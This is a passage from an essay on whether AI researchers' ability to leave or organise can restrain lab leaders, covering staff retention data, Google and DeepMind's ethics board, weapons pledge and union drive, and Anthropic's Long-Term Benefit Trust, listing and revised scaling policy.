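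The retention figures do not support governance as the main explanation either. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while DeepMind is a subsidiary of Google and has no comparable body, yet their figures differ by only two percentage points. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), a separate analysis of engineers, found that Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon kept their staff best, and none of these companies is known for restricting its chief executive. People may also stay because they can't easily leave. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using very high pay and strict non-compete agreements, which stop a person from joining a rival for a time. Courts in California mostly refuse to enforce such agreements, but British courts sometimes do, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

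SignalFire attributes Anthropic's advantage to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, the lack of "title politics" and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. It does not mention the Trust or any other limit on Anthropic's leaders. An investor's guess about what makes staff happy is weak evidence, but it is reason enough not to cite SignalFire's figures as proof that limits on leaders attract researchers.

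Two-year retention at Anthropic and OpenAI differs by 13 percentage points. Even if governance explained the whole difference, it might not be enough to persuade leaders to accept a limit. Among the invented company's 200 scarce researchers, a 13-point difference would mean 26 more departures, costing $520 million, about half of what its leaders would pay to avoid the limit. The comparison is rough because SignalFire counted all staff, and the scarcest researchers may be more or less sensitive to governance than their colleagues.

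Newer figures show the direction of change rather than its size. SignalFire (2026) did not update the comparison of AI companies, but found that their staffing had come to resemble that of big technology companies, with an even larger share of people in recruitment and human resources. Fortune reported in 2026, using findings from the British firm Zeki Data, that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineers while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing out. A day later, The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reported that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers join Anthropic, perhaps using the same data. The Business Index is a newsletter that often uses dramatic headlines, so the figure needs confirmation.

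OpenAI's hiring gains count against the view that researchers are moving towards companies with stronger limits on their leaders. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that two of Google's best-known researchers left in the same week of June 2026. John Jumper, who led work on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. A shared wish for a more restricted chief executive would not explain why they chose different companies.

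### The pay contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025, trying to catch up with its rivals, Meta recruited Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale and, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*, began "throwing around nine-figure deals", worth at least $100 million each. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself, including to people at OpenAI and Anthropic. He controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot remove him against his will. Researchers who refuse to work under an unrestricted leader should therefore have turned his offers down.

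Many people accepted offers from Meta. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* describes how Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, the start-up he co-founded with Ilya Sutskever, for Meta in June 2025, after Meta failed to buy the company. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, also went to Meta after it failed to buy his company. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish article based on Business Insider's reporting, says Meta hired seven people from Thinking Machines, which is run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

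Meta's offers look like a compensating wage differential for working under such a leader, but Meta was also trying to build a team in months, and a company in a hurry pays more whether or not people distrust its leader. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether Meta had to offer more to researchers who worry about its leader than to equally good researchers who don't. Only Meta's recruiters could know that, and they may never have asked candidates about this worry.

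Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, was not willing to match Meta's salaries, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, which cited the company's 80% retention rate to show that it was keeping its people anyway. The rate does not support this because, as TechRepublic explains, it covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Their two years were over by early 2025, before Meta's campaign began. The hiring ratio of 2.68 is more recent, but it could be high even if Anthropic had lost several of its best researchers, as long as it was hiring many other engineers.

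Pay also affects when people leave. Realtid reports that 13 of the 42 people on Thinking Machines' original team had left by early 2026, including three of its six co-founders. Several left just after their first year, when staff at technology companies usually earn their first shares. Anyone who counts departures after a controversy needs to check whether many employees' shares vested that month, because a cluster of departures might otherwise look like a revolt against management. Even then, the timing can't establish why a researcher left, since someone resigning in protest may also wait for her shares to vest.

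xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have found it easier to recruit people than to keep them. In *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, Wayt counted at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since 2023. At that time, two of xAI's founding members had left within a year. Two more co-founders quit within 24 hours in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026). Researchers also resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic that week, so the xAI departures don't clearly show that people left because the company has few published limits.

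Meta and xAI have hired many capable people without offering them any say over their chief executives, so worried researchers can refuse to join such a company without stopping it. But the hiring figures for both companies cover engineers and researchers of all kinds, and safety researchers may be much more selective.

### How companies compete for safety researchers

Besides pay, companies can offer safety researchers computing power, which they need to test safety methods on large models. When OpenAI announced a team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and invited researchers to apply. A company may also give a safety team its own budget, more freedom to choose its projects, or permission to publish results that make the company look bad.

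Stern's findings on biologists suggest that scientists value permission to publish highly, and Burbano cites further research in which more qualified scientists would give up more pay for it. Safety researchers have a further reason to publish, because other companies can use a method only if they know about it. SignalFire's remarks about autonomy at Anthropic suggest that researchers there also value the freedom to choose their work. But a company can grant both without restricting its leaders. If executives can still cut a safety team's computing power the following year, or block a paper that embarrasses them, researchers keep their good working conditions only as long as the executives agree.

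Leaders will usually offer these things before they accept limits on their own power, because they keep control and can often use the extra research to improve a product.

Governance can still be a selling point, because a researcher who fears that her employer will drop its safety commitments may find an outside trust reassuring. It also brings publicity. When Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026, 新智元 listed him alongside the researchers and executives in what it called the company's "dream team". Applicants cannot infer from his fame, however, whether he would vote to replace the company's directors. SignalFire has estimated that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers. The Trust may contribute to that rate, but so may the company's shares, which many candidates expect to rise in value.

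Applicants could test what a company tells them by asking who can change it. A candidate for a safety team might ask who can reassign the team's computing power, how many papers managers have refused to release, and whether the team can take a disagreement to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. A manager can answer the first two questions without admitting anything about who has control, but from the answer to the third she would learn whether the company has a limit on its leaders.

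### What would isolate the effect of governance

Someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 got an employer with an outside trust, but also a smaller company, different colleagues, a model that many programmers liked, and shares that soon rose steeply. By the time Meta was making its offers, OODA Loop put Anthropic's value at $170 billion. Her move cannot show which of these she wanted. Stern could separate pay from scientific freedom because many employers offered biologists many combinations of the two. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and each company's rules on its leaders are the same for every recruit. A comparison between companies therefore measures the combined effect of all their differences, however many researchers it covers.

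A better test would look at one company just before and after it changes its rules, such as when Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy or a company changes its board's powers. Pay and colleagues vary less within a company over a few months than they do between companies. The test also needs a rival company for comparison, in case departures rose across the industry. Suppose that four of a company's 100 safety researchers leave in the six months before it weakens its board and ten leave in the six months after, while departures from a similar team at a rival rise from five to seven. The company's departures rose by six and the rival's by two, so the estimated effect is four departures. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so researchers would need to combine results from several such events.

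Studies could also track who leaves after a company changes its governance, and where they go. If governance is the reason, safety researchers should be more likely to leave than capabilities researchers with the same shares and vesting dates. Those who leave should also go to companies with stronger limits on their leaders, or out of the industry, and rarely to another company whose leader nobody can overrule. If most went to whichever company pays most, that would suggest they left for money. Some people may resign months before the change because they expect it, so the count has to begin when staff first hear of it.

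Good news about governance is harder to study than bad news, because companies tend to announce it while they are growing. Bernanke joined the Trust within weeks of Jumper's move to Anthropic, while the company was heading for a stock-market listing. If applications rose that summer, any of these events could have caused the increase.

Companies could settle part of the question with an experiment like Burbano's. A recruiter at Anthropic could send every candidate the same offer, explain the Trust's powers to a randomly chosen half, and compare how many in each group accept and how much pay they ask for. If almost everyone accepts, the pay would be the more informative result. A more demanding version would add a third group, who would instead be told about a safety policy that executives can rewrite on their own. If the policy attracted as many people as the Trust, candidates would be responding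 to reassurance rather than to an enforceable limit. The experiment would cost almost nothing, but a company that found a large effect would have little reason to publish it, because its staff would learn how much bargaining power they had by threatening to leave.

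## Earlier bargains and protests at Google and DeepMind

Staff at Google and DeepMind have won several concessions since 2014, some of them long enough ago to judge whether they lasted. Google's leaders dropped the best known, a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, after less than seven years. Only one concession, a contract that the two companies reportedly signed before Google bought DeepMind, may have limited what Google's executives could do.

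### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and moved early to recruit many of the best AI researchers. Facebook wanted to buy the company, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, but Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $500 million to $600 million. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board.

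The fullest account of that promise is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article written five years after the sale. A person familiar with the deal told him that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), whenever DeepMind might create it. AGI is a hypothetical program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. If the source was right, the agreement limited Google's leaders by giving DeepMind a legal basis for stopping them from taking over that technology on their own authority.

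Outsiders had no way to check on the agreement or the ethics board. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's questions about the agreement. The Guardian asked about the board for three years and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the company had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. A researcher who joined DeepMind because of the board was therefore relying on the founders' word.

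Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board. If so, the agreement would have moved power from Google's leaders to DeepMind's, which would do little to address concerns about any small group controlling powerful AI. The agreement also covered only AGI, so someone would have had to decide when AGI had arrived. A company that expected to lose control of its technology at that point would have had a reason to deny that it had.

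The founders had bargaining power largely because they could refuse to sell, whereas an employee can only refuse to work. They had another potential buyer and, according to Hodson, enough cash to carry on alone. After the sale they depended on Google for money and computing power. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and lost £282 million. But the founders kept the loyalty of their researchers, many of whom felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, since Google would rather have those people at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple.

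DeepMind's founders were less keen on limits on themselves. When DeepMind began to handle patient data from British hospitals, Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel to scrutinise the work. One member, Mike Bracken, asked him to give the panel the powers of non-executive directors. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at the idea, though DeepMind said it did not recall this. Bracken resigned in December 2017. The panel had no power to stop the work, but its head, Julian Huppert, replied that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality.

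In November 2018 Google announced it was absorbing DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, but MIT Technology Review wrote in *Google’s decision to absorb DeepMind’s health division has sparked privacy fears* that the company seemed to be weakening its commitment. Some health staff planned to leave, but the merger went ahead.

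### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's managers also sought a legal structure that would make the company more independent of Google. The options included a partial spinout and a structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

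DeepMind's managers had asked for more independence from Google, but Google instead gave them a review board whose members it appointed. Such a board can restrain a DeepMind researcher, or even Hassabis, but it can't restrain the people who appoint its members. Money was probably a major reason for Google's refusal. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and a parent company that covers such losses wants something in return. Hassabis stayed for five more years after the talks failed, so Google lost little by refusing him.

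It is not publicly known whether the 2014 agreement still has any force. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to take a new role as chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the end of the barrier between DeepMind and its parent. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. It may, but the researchers' loyalty to Hassabis was one of the few things that made that autonomy hard for Google to remove, and he can't simply pass that loyalty on to his successor.

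### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* traces this pledge to the protests.

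Staff got most of what they had asked for, though Google said it would go on working with armed forces in other areas. The protests are the most likely cause of the change, since no new law required it and no large customer had demanded it, although bad publicity must have helped. But Google gave up little money, since the contract brought in a tiny fraction of its revenue, and the Pentagon needed Google's engineers more than Google needed the Pentagon's money. Belfield's point about veto players fits well here because the engineers only had to refuse.

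For a while, the pledge affected what Google did. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. Maven continued without Google. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the US has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

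Nobody outside Google's management could enforce the pledge. Employees could not sue over it, no outside body could block a contract that broke it, and the executives who had published it could change it at any time. Because the promise was public, breaking it would embarrass them.

In 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council after nine days. Another member had already resigned and outside critics had joined in, so the pressure did not come only from staff. The council could only give advice, so ending it removed no limit on Google's leaders. But as in the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, staff pressure worked against a body that was meant to oversee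 the company.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. Hassabis, who had once made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. In 2024, Google fired 28 employees who had taken part in protests against the contract, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). That May, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. A DeepMind developer told The National that management had ignored two petitions with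 hundreds of signatures each and had answered questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team.

Competition may explain why petitions worked in 2018 but failed later. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition between AI companies weakens ethical oversight even where the formal bodies survive, because reviewers have less time and less power to pursue objections. By 2025 Google was competing with OpenAI for the lead in AI, which it had not been doing in 2018. But Frimpong relied on documents and published reports about four companies, all under strong competitive pressure, and so could not compare them with a company under less. Other changes may also have contributed. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, which left Google's objectors with fewer places to go. Military contracts had also become much larger, so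 giving them up would have been more expensive.

### The union drive at DeepMind

After Google dropped the pledge, some of DeepMind's London staff began to organise a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. They asked the company for recognition in May 2026, shortly after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Under the terms reported in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the Pentagon may use the technology for "any lawful use", though not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google cannot veto the government's decisions about how to use it, so the company's leaders cannot enforce these limits, just as nobody could enforce the earlier pledge against them.

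More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and some Google staff had already joined OpenAI staff in a letter about military AI. The 600 were roughly 0.3% of a workforce of about 190,000, whereas the 2018 Maven petition attracted nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000. Opposition may have shrunk, but employees may also have become more afraid to sign after the firings of 2024.

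Among DeepMind's existing members of the Communication Workers Union, 98% of those who voted backed a request for recognition. Headlines in May 2026 described this as DeepMind's staff voting to unionise, but the voters may be a small part of the office. They demanded an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, the return of the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body, and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. The ethics body comes closest to limiting leaders, provided that Google could not choose or dismiss its members. A right to refuse would protect individual consciences, but Google could give the same work to someone else.

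Google met the unions but did not recognise them voluntarily. A union official told WIRED that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A company spokesperson said Google had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. By 1 December staff were still waiting to vote.

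If the unions win, Google will be legally required to respect the result, whereas its AI Principles were not legally binding. But the law may not cover what the staff care about. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reported that British law limits unions' influence to things like working conditions. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), management now argues similarly that staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. If management is right, staff will have an enforceable right to negotiate only about matters that were never in dispute, and will have to use strikes or publicity to influence the company's choice of contracts.

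They have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would come to work but make no significant improvements to Google's Gemini models. This could solve one problem with resigning, because strikers can hurt the company without leaving it to people who care less. Nobody seems close to trying it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped organise the union, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year."

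Liguori's resignation did not change Google's military contracts, but it did lead the company to relax a lifelong ban on employees criticising it. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, so her departure did little to slow Gemini. She also told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. After an outcry among staff, Google assured them that it would not enforce the clause against former employees and dropped the lifelong ban from new contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Staff also wanted it removed from existing contracts, and Steinhorn reported in December that the company was looking at ways to do this.

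The staff Steinhorn interviewed think they have a lot of leverage, because researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. Steinhorn's newsletter is sympathetic to the union, but recent departures from Google support the point about scarcity. The engineers who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to large offers from rivals, Google's poor results in coding, and the chance to get shares in companies before they go public. The departures don't show that military work is driving people away. As long as Google's executives believe the engineers' explanation, higher pay will seem to them a better way to keep people than giving up a contract.

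### How far the comparison goes

The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, and it is not known what happened to the ethics board's reported legal powers. There are too few cases, all under one parent company, to predict how long a concession will last elsewhere. The record also leaves out concessions that never made the news, such as contracts that Google's managers may have declined after 2018 for fear of another petition. The cases do show that a frontier company can keep a promise for years and still drop it quickly once it becomes expensive, if nobody else has the power to object.

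Google differs from newer companies on both sides of the bargaining condition. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it can survive the loss of many AI researchers, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle. But what staff asked Google to give up in 2018 was marginal to its business, while a newer company that agreed to let outsiders delay its main model would risk most of its income. Google's founders also hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so the board was never likely to side with staff against them.

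Most of the protesters at Google objected to what armed forces would do with the technology, not to how much power Google's own executives had. They failed to limit those executives partly because most of them weren't asking for that. Employees' concerns may be changing. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff were interested in organising because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power, though this is an outsider's account of another company.

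DeepMind's founders came closest to obtaining a real limit before they sold the company to Google, when they could still refuse the deal. Researchers who start a company have a similar chance to write its rules before investors and customers depend on it, but many of those rules will apply to the researchers themselves.

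## Companies founded by researchers who left

Researchers who resign to start a company also create an employer that others can join. Anthropic is the best evidence of how such founders use their freedom to set a company's rules. Its founders left OpenAI and gave outsiders the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. Then, as they prepared to list the company on the stock market in November 2026, they gave themselves just over half the votes on most other matters.

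### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

A group of OpenAI staff left in late 2020 and early 2021 to found Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, and his sister Daniela. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, but the charter's commitment to developing powerful AI safely was evidently not enough to keep him at the company.

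The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* gives the usual account, that safety researchers left because they objected to OpenAI's commercial direction. Amodei has denied part of this. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group did not leave over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI, since he had helped turn GPT-3 into a product himself. He said they disagreed about how to do these things, and that leaving with people he trusted was more productive than arguing with someone else's vision.

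Sam Altman has offered two explanations. In a New Yorker profile in April 2026, quoted by The Decoder, he said that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety. In November, news stories reported him as saying that leaders who left OpenAI to start rivals trusted only themselves. The remark comes from an interview with the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani on *Figuring Out*, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Shamani asked why Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Elon Musk had all gone their own ways. Without naming any of them, Altman answered that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because the stakes are so high. When Shamani asked whether they left over methods or over fear of someone else holding too much power, Altman said the two went together, since people who think a leader's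 approach is bad don't want power concentrated in his hands.

Altman has an obvious interest in making people who left him sound self-important, but his account is close to Amodei's. Both men describe a loss of trust in whoever was in charge, more than a dispute over a particular safety measure. If they are right, the rules the founders set for their own companies matter a great deal, because people who would not trust Altman with so much power might still expect others to trust them with it.

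### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That duty leaves directors a lot of discretion. The founders therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, about two years after they started the company.

The Trust holds Class T stock, which pays no dividends and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business but gives the trustees the power to elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of the company's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The company must also give the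 trustees advance notice of some important decisions.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, and Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The original trustees included two AI safety experts, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, but both had left by the spring of 2024. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Later appointees include national security expert Richard Fontaine, law and international affairs specialist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Ben Bernanke.

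The Trust took almost three years to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board. Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now outnumbered the rest. Kingston judged that the company had only "kinda" kept its promise to hand over a majority by September 2027.

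By October the Trust lacked a majority because one of its four board seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), listed seven seats in all. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders, who are mostly investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Narasimhan, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive breaks ties. Until the trustees filled the vacant seat, their directors needed the vote of at least one other director to win.

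With all four seats filled, the Trust limits the company's leaders. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but four directors can, and if they refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who will. Nobody has publicly tried this. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and staff.

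TIME reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, but the article doesn't make clear what he meant. He may have meant that a board with duties to shareholders as well as the public would handle a dispute better, and he may be right. But if he meant that nobody could dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of investors and staff, the Trust limits Amodei much less than its legal powers suggest.

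### Who can overrule the trustees

The founders allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they did this because the Trust is an experiment, and that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power.

The LessWrong essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that these terms could leave the Trust with no real power. If overruling the trustees takes nearly every shareholder, they are fairly secure, but if a few large holders are enough, the trustees can act only while those holders allow it. Outsiders can't check which is the case because the agreement governing the Trust isn't public. loops found no override in Anthropic's public certificate of incorporation, which requires the Trust's consent to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares. Any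 override must therefore be in the unpublished agreement. A research paper that Fortune (2026) described in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but gave investors' power to end the arrangement as the key difference.

The essay quotes a reply, apparently from Israel, that Amazon and Google own no voting shares and so would not count towards any supermajority. This addresses the fear that the two companies could abolish the Trust, but it also increases everyone else's share of the vote, which makes it easier for founders and staff to overrule the Trust. Suppose that founders and staff owned 40% of a company's shares and two investors without votes owned 30%. The founders and staff would then cast 40 of every 70 votes, or 57%.

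There is still a good argument for letting someone override the Trust. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or fall under someone's influence, and if nobody could remove them, five people would hold the unchecked power that the Trust is meant to prevent. Deciding who should hold the override is difficult, because it weakens a limit on leaders most when the leaders themselves can use it.

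### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of the company's stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires |
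| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders together therefore control the other three seats and every general shareholder vote, however many ordinary shares the company sells. As a group, they are less accountable to shareholders than before. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that the founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote, so any four of them can direct it. Dario Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him, which a founder with a personal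 majority would not. But one of the other six is his sister, and the seven have worked closely together for years.

The effect of these changes on the Trust depends on the employees' stock. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On this reading, the executives whom the Trust is supposed to restrain can override it only with their staff's help. Staff could protect the Trust by refusing to vote with the founders. Unlike a threat to resign, this would do them no harm unless managers retaliated.

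Whether staff would do so is less clear. According to thezvi, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an early employee with a large pledge has far more votes than a safety researcher who joined last year. People who have given away much of their stock have less of their own money at stake, though they may still want their charities to receive as much as possible. If employees lose their votes when they resign, the staff most likely to defend the Trust will weaken it by leaving, just as Hirschman's worried parents weakened the state school.

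The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks the company anticipates transformative AI well before that. If transformative AI does arrive that early, the founders will have the most control in the years when the danger of leaders abusing AI is greatest.

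thezvi also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its choice of directors supports this. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and neither is known for AI research. Experience of running large organisations may help them judge whether a chief executive is abusing his position. But to judge whether a model is dangerous, or whether it has a hidden loyalty, they will depend on what Anthropic's own staff tell them. KSL also reports that the Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule on independent nominations, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The Trust's own power has therefore given an executive a role that most listed companies reserve for outsiders.

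The listing strengthened one limit slightly. Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if directors neglect its public purpose, but in a private company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that meant a stake worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough, so many more investors can now sue. They would still have to persuade a court to overrule directors on a question of judgement, and people harmed by the company's AI can't sue this way unless they own shares.

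### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's other limits on itself have not lasted as well as the Trust. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It requires Anthropic to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, but Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

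Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This is a serious argument, and many people who work on AI safety accept some version of it, but any company in a close race can use it. OpenAI, for example, could cite competition from Anthropic as its reason for not pausing. Anthropic's founders knew in 2023 that they would have rivals, so a pledge that depended on having no close competitor was never likely to apply when it mattered.

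Anthropic had loosened an earlier restraint in the same way. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but delayed its release to avoid speeding up progress in AI. It began selling Claude in 2023, saying that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By late 2026 Anthropic was among the companies advancing AI fastest.

The Trust did not prevent the change to the pause pledge, and may not have been able to. Under the policy's rules, Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting the trustees, so Amodei could not rewrite the policy alone, but the trustees could not veto a revision. The directors the trustees had elected did not become a majority until seven weeks after the new version took effect, so this case does not show whether a board controlled by the Trust would have kept the pledge. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan may well agree with Anthropic's argument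 about competitors.

It is also unclear whether anyone resigned over the revision. One Anthropic researcher left publicly about two weeks before it took effect, and Jacob Coxon resigned in September, more than six months afterwards. The dates don't rule out a connection, because staff may see drafts early and may wait for their shares to vest. But a dispute that drove people out would normally produce a cluster of departures soon after the news, not two resignations seven months apart. Staff may have agreed with the new policy, since someone who joined Anthropic because she wanted careful people to develop the most advanced AI has little reason to demand that they stop.

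Financial commitments also make a pause harder than it was in 2023. The Tech Portal reports that by the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Almost $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a delay of some months. But each new contract for computing power makes it more expensive to accept a rule that can stop a release.

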